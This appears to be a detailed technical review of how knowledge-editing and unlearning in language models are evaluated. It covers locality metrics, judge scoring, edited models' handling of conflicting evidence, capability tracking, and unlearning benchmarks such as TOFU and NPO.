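Locality tests can also miss damage, as in the single-edit collapse where the ruined model had perfect locality. The usual prompts never mention the edited subject, so they can miss errors that appear only when it is mentioned. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) report that after a ROME edit moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre led GPT-2-medium to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such intrusive edits "loud facts".

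Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit statement in front of each locality prompt. If the edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". A model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to "French" than to "English". The table shows results for single edits of GPT-J.

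| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The damage from an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models' scores in the same column. For ROME, that gap grows from 4 points to 30, and constrained fine-tuning moves from tied for last among the three methods to first.

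Comparing only "French" with "English" also misses changes to every other token. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the complete set of next-token probabilities before and after the edit:

KL = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / P\*(w) )

P(w) is the probability that the unedited model assigns to token w, P\*(w) is the edited model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. KL is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and has no upper limit.

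Suppose the unedited model gives "French" 60%, "English" 10% and some third token 30%. After the edit, the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. "French" still beats "English", so the model passes the locality test, but

KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.40

On GPT-J, adding the edit statement raised ROME's KL divergence about fivefold and MEMIT's elevenfold, but constrained fine-tuning's by only about 60%. The published values are implausibly small. ROME's, for example, is 0.000018, but editing with ROME changed the average gap between the probabilities of the right and the edited answer by 0.23, which a KL that small could not produce. The code may have averaged the KL terms for the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing them. In that case, ROME's true value would be about 0.9, and comparisons between methods would still hold.

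### Locality scores of an unedited model

An unedited model should score perfectly on locality, since nothing has changed. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that it scores far lower on common tests, because they compare the model's behaviour with a fixed answer instead of its earlier behaviour.

Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 zsRE locality questions, and a judge model found that only 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Under teacher forcing, the model matched 40.6% of answer tokens on the questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on those where it disagreed. Knowing the fact added only 3 points. The rest of the score came mostly from fluency. Once teacher forcing supplies "Massachusetts", for example, a model will tend to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

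Exact matching has the opposite fault. It rejects equivalent answers that are worded differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even on questions where the model agreed with the dataset, it reproduced the expected wording only 0.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues also object that pass-or-fail scoring reduces gradual change to a yes or no.

Editing can even appear to improve locality. After 2,000 simultaneous edits, the zsRE token score rose from 38.6% to 43.3% with MEMIT and to 48.0% with a method called AdaEdit. The edits probably taught the model to reply with a short phrase, the answer format used in the test.

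Liu and colleagues propose measuring change from the unedited model directly, with KL or with top-k overlap. If A and B are the sets of the k most probable next tokens before and after the edit,

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

They compute both scores at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so the answer's fluency cannot affect them. To test the scores, they made the part of MEMIT that protects other knowledge 10,000 times weaker. On CounterFact, the usual two-answer comparison fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while top-1 overlap (k = 1) fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

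This test somewhat favours the new scores, because they measure change from the original model, which MEMIT's protection penalises. Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on each of two datasets. The two rankings nearly agreed when based on top-1 overlap (rank correlation 0.97), but not when based on the usual locality scores (−0.09). Some disagreement is to be expected with the locality scores, because one dataset uses a two-answer score and the other a token-matching score.

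Top-k overlap also counts harmless changes. If a model used to begin its answer with "The actor" and now begins with the actor's name, its top token has changed although its knowledge has not. The score also covers only one position, so it cannot detect a loop that starts ten tokens later. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Separating the fact from the format

A good reason to use constrained tests is that they isolate the edited fact from formatting and verbosity. A model that answers correctly and then rambles has learned the fact, and a researcher who wants to know whether the edit worked should not count it as a failure. The judge in *The Mirage of Model Editing* is instructed to mark a repeated answer as wrong even if it is correct, so the Röntgen loop fails. By contrast, the judge in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which grades unedited models, has to assess only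 the requested fact. Yang and colleagues do not report how many answers failed because of loops, irrelevant text or false statements, so their 39% is the rate of usable answers, and the share of edits that worked may be higher.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, make part of this argument. They object that judges often read up to 512 tokens to grade an answer of fewer than five. They scored sequential edits of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in three ways (RLEdit and UltraEdit are two more recent methods that change the weights):

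| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match, own tokens | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The judge gave AlphaEdit a higher score than exact matching did and RLEdit a lower one, so neither method is consistently stricter. With teacher forcing, the unedited model already scored almost 50%, so UltraEdit's 89.9% is a gain of 44 points.

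Searching free text for the right answer can pass a model that answered wrongly. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that these false passes became more common as the text got longer. One model passed a question about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked because it mentioned that he was born in Rome. The choice of score also changed which editing method looked best. On CounterFact edits of GPT-J, MEMIT came first of four methods when the test compared two answers and last when each answer token had to be the most probable.

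But the argument for constrained tests does not cover later text that contradicts the answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes an edited model that gave the new fact and then retracted it, so a test that stopped at the answer would have passed the model. Ren and colleagues saw similar behavior in models that reason before they answer.

Each test therefore supports a different claim:

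| Test | What a good score establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-answer comparison | The model prefers one answer to the other | Whether it would write either |
| Teacher forcing | The model predicts most answer tokens when given the correct ones before them | Whether it can start the answer and stop after it |
| Free generation with a judge | The model gives a usable answer to that prompt | If the score is low, whether the fact or the format failed |
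| KL or top-k overlap | Next-token predictions have changed little | What the model writes later and, if the score is bad, whether the change did harm |

Researchers can separate a failed edit from a rambling answer by judging the same freely generated output twice, once cut to the length of the target answer and once whole. In the Llama-3-8b experiment, ROME scored 78.3% on the cut output and 55.6% on the whole output, so about 23 percentage points of its failures came from what the model wrote after the cut. Running the unedited model on questions it already answers correctly would show how much of that rambling predates the edit.

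An edited model that gives a correct, well-formed answer may still retain the old one. One edited model in the study by Gu and colleagues gave the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly, but chose its original answer, "New Gods", when the prompt listed both.

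## A model that keeps its benchmark score and judges evidence worse

The tests described so far check how an edited model answers a question. Many systems also supply documents with the question, and a document can contradict what the model learned in training. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, a single-author preprint, Anand (2026) tested whether 1,000 edits change how a model resolves such conflicts about unedited facts.

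The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the edits came from CounterFact. Anand used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix without changing the matrix. Anand ran LoRA at an aggressive and a gentle setting. The test facts shared no subject with the edits. Of 500 candidate facts, 174 passed the main filter, which required the unedited model to answer correctly and confidently with three prompt templates.

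### Memory against a supplied passage

Each test compares two answers: the one the unedited model gives without a passage (the memory answer) and a competing one. For a question q and a passage c, the score is

M = ln P(competing answer | q, c) − ln P(memory answer | q, c)

Suppose a passage says the Space Needle is in Paris. If the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% and "Paris" 3%, M is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3, so the model is more likely to give the answer from memory than the one in the passage. If the two probabilities were swapped, M would be about +3 and the passage's answer would be more likely.

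Each question comes with four passages. One agrees with the model's memory. The other three give the same competing answer but present it as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim with unsupported authority. The model should follow the update and keep to its memory in the other two cases. It can tell these three apart only by their wording, so the test measures how well it responds to the way a passage presents a claim.

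Anand then sets the sign of this value, called A, so that a positive A always favours the passage's answer. The average change in A after editing can be small even when the effect is large. Suppose A is −12, −4, 4 and 12 for four facts before editing, and −3, −1, 1 and 3 afterwards. The average change is zero, but the spread has shrunk by three quarters.

In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the standard deviation of A on plain false claims fell from 12.08 to 5.56. A changed by −2.70 on average, with a median change of −6.06, so on the typical fact the model moved towards its memory. Yet it followed the passage more often than before. This can happen because the decision changes only when A crosses zero. A rise from −1 to +1 switches the decision to the passage, while a drop from 20 to 8 lowers the average without changing the decision.

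### Risk and coverage

A smaller spread is harmless by itself, but it matters if a system treats |A| as confidence and declines to answer when confidence is low. To measure the effect, Anand ranks the decisions from the largest |A| to the smallest. Coverage is the share of decisions the system accepts, starting from the top, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

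Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets the same one wrong before and after editing. Before editing, the model is least confident in that decision, and after editing it is most confident in it.

| Coverage | Before: next decision | Before: risk | After: next decision | After: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Right | 0% | Wrong | 100% |
| 50% | Right | 0% | Right | 50% |
| 75% | Right | 0% | Right | 33% |
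| 100% | Wrong | 25% | Right | 25% |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.06 | | 0.52 |

Accuracy is 75% both before and after editing. The unedited model could avoid its only error by declining to answer the question it is least confident about, but the edited model would lose a correct answer by doing the same.

Halving every A would leave the ranking and the AURC unchanged. But AURC also rises when more decisions are wrong, contrary to Anand's claim that it changes only when the ranking does. With a random ranking, AURC would equal the overall error rate.

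### Results after 1,000 edits

The table shows the results on Qwen, with the most severe of the random-noise controls for comparison.

| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of A, relative to unedited | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise matched in size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
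| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |
| Most severe noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | – | 0.088 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised AURC by 0.107. According to the paper's abstract, the error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions rose by 12.5 points, from 21.7% to 34.2%, about three times the rise in overall error. Overall error must therefore have risen by only about 4 points, too little to explain the whole increase in AURC.

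MEMIT had nearly the same effect on AURC as gentle LoRA, but it shifted decisions in the opposite direction. The median A moved by −8.47 with gentle LoRA, towards memory, and by +1.69 with MEMIT, towards the passage. A general preference for one source therefore does not explain the harm. AlphaEdit raised AURC more, but this result is hard to interpret because the model was at chance on MMLU.

Anand also tested how MEMIT's changes to each of five layers affected the spread. Applying any one layer's change alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03, and leaving out any one layer's change restored about half of the lost spread. Neither test identified a single layer responsible for the loss. But MEMIT divides each edit among these layers, so one layer's change also makes only part of the edit.

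### What each control rules out

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Repeat the evaluation on the unedited model | The measurement itself creates the change |
| Norm-matched noise | Add random changes as large as an editor's, in the same layers | Any weight change of that size does the same harm |
| Noise at five severities | Increase the noise in steps | General loss of ability does the harm |
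| Shuffled targets | Make the same edits, but give each one another fact's answer | The editing procedure does the harm, whatever the facts |
| Temperature matching | Rescale the unedited model's confidence by one number to match the edited model's | The edited model differs only in overall confidence |

The no-edit runs reproduced the original scores, and norm-matched noise raised AURC by only 0.005. But the paper lists just one set of norm-matched runs for Qwen, so the noise cannot match the size of every editor's changes.

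The five severities of random noise produce a damage curve, which shows how much AURC rises when noise lowers MMLU by a given amount. MEMIT, gentle LoRA and aggressive LoRA all lie well above the curve, meaning they raise AURC much more than noise that lowers MMLU by the same amount. MEMIT raised AURC by 0.102 with MMLU at 60.5%, whereas noise that cut MMLU to 37.25% raised AURC by 0.088.

Another noise run, which gives a closer comparison with MEMIT, did slightly more general damage, with MMLU at 56.5% and perplexity at 12.44. On plain false claims, the spread of A was about 0.99 after this noise and 0.62 after MEMIT (95% interval for the difference, 0.28 to 0.45). The noise produced a median shift towards the passage of 1.25, compared with 1.69 for MEMIT. General damage could therefore explain the shift but not the smaller spread.

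After 100 edits, one of the editors, aggressive LoRA, narrowed the spread about as much with shuffled answers as with the intended ones (ratios of 0.45 and 0.49). Anand concluded that fine-tuning itself had caused the effect and moved that setting out of the main results. The pilot figures on the mean and median appear to come from the same setting, since 5.56/12.08 is 0.46.

At 1,000 edits, this control stopped working because the shuffled answers badly damaged the models. MMLU fell to 28.25% with MEMIT and 38.75% with LoRA. The listed Qwen runs also include no shuffled version of gentle LoRA, so its effect could come from fine-tuning in general, as the aggressive setting's effect apparently did.

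### Perplexity, sample size and edit order

Gentle LoRA raised perplexity from 9.80 to 22.07 after 100 edits and eventually to 28.96, so it damaged the model in a way that MMLU did not detect, as Anand acknowledges. Anand points out that the most severe noise raised perplexity to a similar level (25.97) and did less harm. But the noise did 82% as much harm as gentle LoRA at a slightly lower perplexity, so if perplexity measures ordinary damage better than MMLU does, such damage could explain most of gentle LoRA's effect. MEMIT is stronger evidence of a specific effect because it raised perplexity only to 11.49.

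The MMLU scores are also less exact than "unchanged to four decimal places" suggests. The paper does not state the number of questions, but every score in its list of 57 Qwen checkpoints is a multiple of 0.0025, or 1/400. The test therefore probably had 400 questions, and the model got 251 right before and after editing. The standard error of one such score is

√(0.6275 × 0.3725 / 400) ≈ 0.024

so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 67.5%.

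Both models presumably answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference then depends on how many answers changed. If 20 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right, the score would stay the same, but the standard error would be √40/400, or 1.6 points. A true loss of 3 points would still be compatible with that result. Chance movement of this size would also help explain why aggressive LoRA scored 66.5% after 100 edits, almost 4 points above the unedited model.

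Anand shuffled the same 1,000 edits with different random seeds to see how much their order affected the results. On Qwen, MEMIT raised AURC by 0.102 in one order and 0.107 in another. The paper lists only one order for gentle LoRA on Qwen, although its main claim depends on that run.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, gentle LoRA raised AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three orders. Each increase was more than ten times the largest value from a noise control, but the threefold range leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Anand claims only that the effect exists on this model and has the same direction. On Qwen, gentle LoRA also raised AURC with paraphrased questions (by 0.135), with test facts that shared no relation with the edits (0.118) and on zsRE (0.074), though the zsRE test had only 66 facts.

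### The retrieval test

How a model compares two fixed answers may not predict how it writes its own, so Anand also tested open-ended answers with retrieved documents. Each question had a correct document, an outdated one and an adversarial one, in a collection with 600 unrelated documents. A search program picked three documents per question, and every model received the same three. These were always the question's correct, outdated and adversarial documents, so two of the three were misleading, which makes the test much harder than ordinary retrieval.

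The unedited model answered 103 of 174 questions correctly (59.2%), compared with 82 (47.1%) after gentle LoRA, 79 (45.4%) after MEMIT and 5 (2.9%) after AlphaEdit. The paper gives no retrieval result for a model damaged by noise, so this test cannot show how much of the drop is specific to editing.

Anand reports that ranking five checkpoints from two editors by AURC gave the correct order of retrieval accuracy. Those five cannot include both gentle LoRA and MEMIT after 1,000 edits, because gentle LoRA had the larger rise in AURC but the higher accuracy. The two differ in accuracy by only three answers, so their relative order means little.

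For individual questions, the measure worked with only one editor. After gentle LoRA, A predicted which questions the model would get wrong with a score of 0.701, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the unedited model's confidence scored 0.523. With MEMIT, A scored 0.513 and the unedited model's confidence scored 0.603. A large rise in AURC may be a reason not to use a model with retrieved documents, but it cannot reliably identify which of the model's answers are wrong.

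### Editors at chance level

Three pairings of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU despite perfect edit success: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). AlphaEdit's result is surprising because the method's projection should protect ordinary knowledge. The paper's appendix shows that this result varied widely between runs.

| AlphaEdit on Qwen, 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity |
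|---|---|---|
| Main run | 27.50% | 30.70 |
| Second order of edits | 24.50% | 1,766.24 |
| Third order of edits | 51.75% | 15.31 |
| Batches of 50 | 22.75% | 63.06 |
| Batches of 200 | 57.50% | 11.90 |

Depending only on the order of the edits, the model's score either fell to chance level or dropped moderately. Larger batches did less damage, perhaps because they change the weights fewer times. Making 1,000 edits takes 20 updates in batches of 50 but only five in batches of 200. After 100 edits, the model still scored about 62% or 63% in every run.

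Other researchers have published better and worse results for AlphaEdit on Qwen models. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and added newer models. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts. *BetaEdit* (2026), *Moir* (2026) and the FisherEdit study by Yang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with their own methods.

| Study | Model | Edits | Result with AlphaEdit |
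|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 975, in batches of 100 | Edit success 100%, locality 66% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Qwen2.5-3B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | Edit success 99.8%, locality 80% (84% before) |
| *Beyond Memorization* | Qwen, 7B | Up to 100 | HellaSwag 80.0% (80.4% before) |
| *BetaEdit* | Qwen3 | 5,000 | Edit success 0% on CounterFact, 89% on zsRE |
| *Moir* | Qwen3 | Up to 5,000 in sequence | Mathematics and coding near zero |

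The good results conflict with Anand's less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues edited the same Qwen model as Anand, with almost the same number of edits, but they tested general abilities only on Llama-3-8B. Suresh and Hariharan did not test general abilities on Qwen either. Anand's collapsed models also had high edit success, so high edit success does not show that those Qwen models still worked. *Beyond Memorization* tested a general ability, but at 100 edits, where Anand also found almost no loss.

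The settings may explain part of the collapse. Anand kept EasyEdit's default settings, but saved computing time by estimating the statistics of ordinary text from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. AlphaEdit builds its projection from these statistics. In *Moir*, AlphaEdit ruined Qwen3's performance in mathematics and coding when the statistics came from Wikipedia, but both stayed near their original level when it used the paper's alternative statistics. OLMo2 and Llama3 stayed stable with either set of statistics.

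Llama models seem to withstand more AlphaEdit edits before degrading. Suresh and Hariharan found that several of Llama3-8B's abilities began to decline after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, its F1 score on MMLU had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

Their edited models also wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, although edit success, paraphrase and locality scores on the original models matched the published values. Part of the problem was a text-generation function that seemed to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. Replacing it appeared to fix the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the remaining incoherence.

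### What a model can do and how it responds

MMLU covers only one kind of ability. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled a wider battery from 28 existing benchmarks and sorted the tests into three groups:

- Competence (CAN) is what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- Behaviour (WILL) is what it does by default, including whether it answers or refuses, how much it writes and how often it hedges.
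- Protocol (HOW) is how reliably it carries out instructions, keeps to a required format, uses tools and cites sources.

CapTrack reports each score as a percentage change from the original model and calls a loss of more than 20% catastrophic. In one example, further training on legal texts raised an 80-billion-weight Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.4% but lowered its performance across languages by 16.4%. This was broad training, not an edit, but a general-knowledge test would not have shown the loss in either case.

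In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) applied CapTrack to edited models. They updated five models of 4 to 8 billion weights with 283 findings on cancer treatments, in 48 weekly batches. Each finding stated whether one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another. The table shows average losses for several of the methods. O-LoRA and SEEKR are forms of LoRA designed to limit forgetting.

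| Method | Competence | Behaviour | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 78.7% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| MEMIT | 35.5% | 26.0% | 39.4% |
| WISE | 10.2% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| O-LoRA | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| SEEKR | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| GRACE | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT reduced competence as well as behaviour and protocol, so the edits changed more than the models' style of answering. The small losses at the bottom of the table are less certain. The averages count every improvement as zero, so random variation alone produces a loss. If half the scores rose by 4% and half fell by 4%, the table would show a loss of 2%. WISE and GRACE also ran on a smaller sample of the tests, which adds variation.

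AlphaEdit did far worse here than in most other studies, despite fewer edits. MedKIT tuned each method on earlier findings, so default settings are not the reason. The small batches, averaging about six findings, may have contributed, since AlphaEdit also did worse with small batches in Anand's runs. The edits also repeatedly pushed the models towards the same three answers, which could have affected other text.

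MedKIT's update test detected AlphaEdit's failure, unlike the edit-success score in Anand's study, because the model had to write the correct label instead of preferring one answer to another. On Qwen-3-4B, accuracy on the new findings fell by 15.6 points.

But the same test did not detect the damage MEMIT did to Qwen-3-4B. Accuracy on the new findings rose by 45.4 points and locality fell by only 3.8. When the model had to compare the same treatments in its own words, its score fell by 72.6 points on a 100-point scale. AlphaEdit lowered that score by exactly the same amount, which suggests both edited models had reached the bottom of the scale.

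CapTrack could still miss the problem that Anand measured. Its reading and faithfulness tests check whether a model uses a supplied text correctly and avoids unsupported claims. None of the benchmarks it lists is designed to give a model a false passage that contradicts a fact the model already knows, then check whether the model's most confident choices are correct.

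## Unlearning, where forgetting is the aim

An evaluator can test a fact edit by checking whether the model gives the new answer. Unlearning has no new answer to look for, so the evaluator can only check that the old one no longer appears, and a model too damaged to write coherent text would also pass that check.

Suppose three models each score 25%, or chance level, on a four-option test about the forget set. The first has lost only the knowledge it was meant to forget, and the second has collapsed. The third still has the knowledge but refuses to discuss the topic, and the scoring program picks a random option whenever a model refuses. All figures in this table are invented.

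| Test | Selective model | Collapsed model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Related questions | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| General questions | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| Written answer to a forget question | A plausible wrong answer | A loop | "I don't know" |
| The same, after the evaluator writes "The answer is:" | A wrong answer | A loop | The right answer |

General questions identify the collapsed model but not the refusing one. To identify the refusing model, the evaluator has to read its answers and then get past the refusal, for example by writing the first words of the answer for it.

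Published results show a milder version of the problem. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to Zephyr-7B and tested the resulting models on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. Gradient Difference, described below, cut the biology score from 64% to 27%, and RMU, which distorts the activations for forget-set text, cut it to 29%. These reductions are similar, but MMLU fell from 58% to 43% with Gradient Difference and only to 55% with RMU. The original model scored 33 points above chance on MMLU; Gradient Difference removed 15 of those points and RMU removed 3. MMLU includes some questions on virology and computer security, so a small part of either loss may be intended.

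### Gradient ascent

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss. For an answer y to a question x, the loss is

loss = −ln p(y | x)

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise this loss on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what training on those examples did.

The loss has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when the probability of the answer, p, is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%. By then the model will almost never give the answer, but every further hundredfold drop in p adds 4.6 to the loss, so raising the loss has no natural stopping point.

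The push on the weights also doesn't fade during gradient ascent. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a number called a logit. If p is the probability of the right token, a small increase in that token's logit raises ln p by 1 − p times the increase. Ordinary training moves p toward 1, so 1 − p shrinks and so do the weight updates, but gradient ascent moves p toward 0, so the push is strongest for answers the model has already lost.

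Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this steady push for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance quickly drops to zero and its text turns to gibberish. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that p also falls when the logits of other tokens rise. Making one word very likely everywhere would lower the probability of every forget-set answer, which may be why damaged models often repeat a single word.

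Zhang and colleagues' own method, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), multiplies the push from each example by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer and β is a positive setting. At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.02 once p is a hundredth of p₀, so answers that are already gone barely affect the weights. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to roughly its logarithm.

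### Retain terms

Many methods also train on the retain set. Gradient Difference minimises

total = −loss(forget set) + λ × loss(retain set)

so a change that harms the retain questions now has a cost, and λ sets how high it is. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, describe a second version that penalises the KL divergence between the model's retain-set predictions before and after unlearning.

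Retain terms slow the damage but do not limit it. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, but the forget loss can rise indefinitely. When the two losses are weighted equally (λ = 1), raising the forget loss by 10 lowers the total even if the retain loss rises by 5. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that Gradient Difference still caused a significant loss of general performance.

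### TOFU and its reference model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning under controlled conditions by using invented knowledge. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, then used unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%), called the forget set. They also fine-tuned a separate model on only the remaining authors. This retrained model never saw the forget set, so it shows how a successfully unlearned model should behave.

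A model retrained without the forget set does not score zero on it. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. On TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was fine-tuned on the fictitious authors and 0.98 afterwards. It probably reached 0.36 by reusing words from the question and guessing plausible details. A score of 0.00 after unlearning is therefore a sign of damage rather than thorough forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several methods scored far below the retrained model because most of their answers were nonsense.

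To compare an unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question:

R = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. When the question is what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes, the right answer is historical fiction and one wrong answer is romance. A low R means the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' sets of ratios. Its p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use this p-value as the forget quality, and Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

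The p-value also depends on the number of questions. The smallest forget set covers two authors and has only 40 questions, so the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions must reach about 30 percentage points before the test rejects a match. With 300 questions, a gap of 11 points is enough. Passing on the smallest set is therefore weaker evidence than passing on a larger one. A ruined model can also pass. On the larger forget sets, the models that Maini and colleagues found to have high forget quality had become unusable.

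A second score, model utility, is meant to detect this. It combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low value pulls it down. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues tracked both scores during training. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. Stopping early could prevent the damage, but they found no pattern in when to stop. Adding a retain term did not prevent incoherent text. After two passes through the forget set with the KL version of that term, Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's future plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind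 running running running".

With NPO, raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, but raising it from 2 to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like the retrained model's.

### Why the reference matters and why it is rare

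Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much it has changed, while comparing it with a retrained model shows whether it has changed in the right way. The unlearned model is damaged if it lacks abilities that the retrained model has, and the removal is incomplete if it keeps knowledge that the retrained model lacks. The matched controls used for edits cannot define the intended result like this.

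Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, apply this standard to a model trained without permission on mathematical solutions generated by another model. If the solutions improved its mathematical ability in general, a model retrained without them would be worse at mathematics, so successful unlearning should remove that improvement too. But if a deleted fact also appears in the remaining data, the retrained model would still learn it, so the unlearned model should keep it.

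Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, and the developer may no longer have the full training process or a record of where the data came from. TOFU avoids this problem by adding its facts in a short fine-tuning stage, so producing the reference model takes one more round of fine-tuning. For other cases, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller model retrained without the data or a copy of the model saved before the data was added. Anyone using a substitute should state what it fails to represent.

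Some unlearning requests leave open what the model should forget, and comparing it with a retrained model cannot settle the question. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs, for example, has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. WMDP has this problem because it measures an ability and does not specify which training data to delete.

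A single retrained model is also an imperfect standard, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to TOFU-style comparisons. Retraining several models would show how much variation to expect.

### "Always" and "English"

Li and colleagues published two answers from the small model Llama 3.2 1B that show how forget scores can mislead in opposite ways. Both came from TOFU, where the model was meant to forget 10% of the authors. The scores are the probability of the original answer, ROUGE-L, and a version of the truth ratio in which lower values mean more forgetting.

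| Method | Question | Text after unlearning | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | What do Takashi Nakamura's parents do? | "always", repeated hundreds of times | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | In which language does Hsiao Yun-Hwa write? | "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The first answer is useless despite its perfect scores. The second is fluent and still gives the fact that the model was supposed to forget, although its scores had dropped a long way from 0.98, 1.00 and 0.63. The original answer was that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. The second answer keeps only "writes", "in" and "English", about a fifth of the original's words. Replacing "English" with "Korean" would have lowered ROUGE-L only to about 0.14, because ROUGE-L weights "English" and "in" equally.

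English is also an easy guess for an author's language, so a model that was not trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might give the same answer. Without the retrained model's answer to this question, the example does not prove that any knowledge remained. Li and colleagues' wider comparison is better evidence. A judge model rated how close answers were in meaning to the originals, and NPO's answers were considerably closer than the retrained model's.

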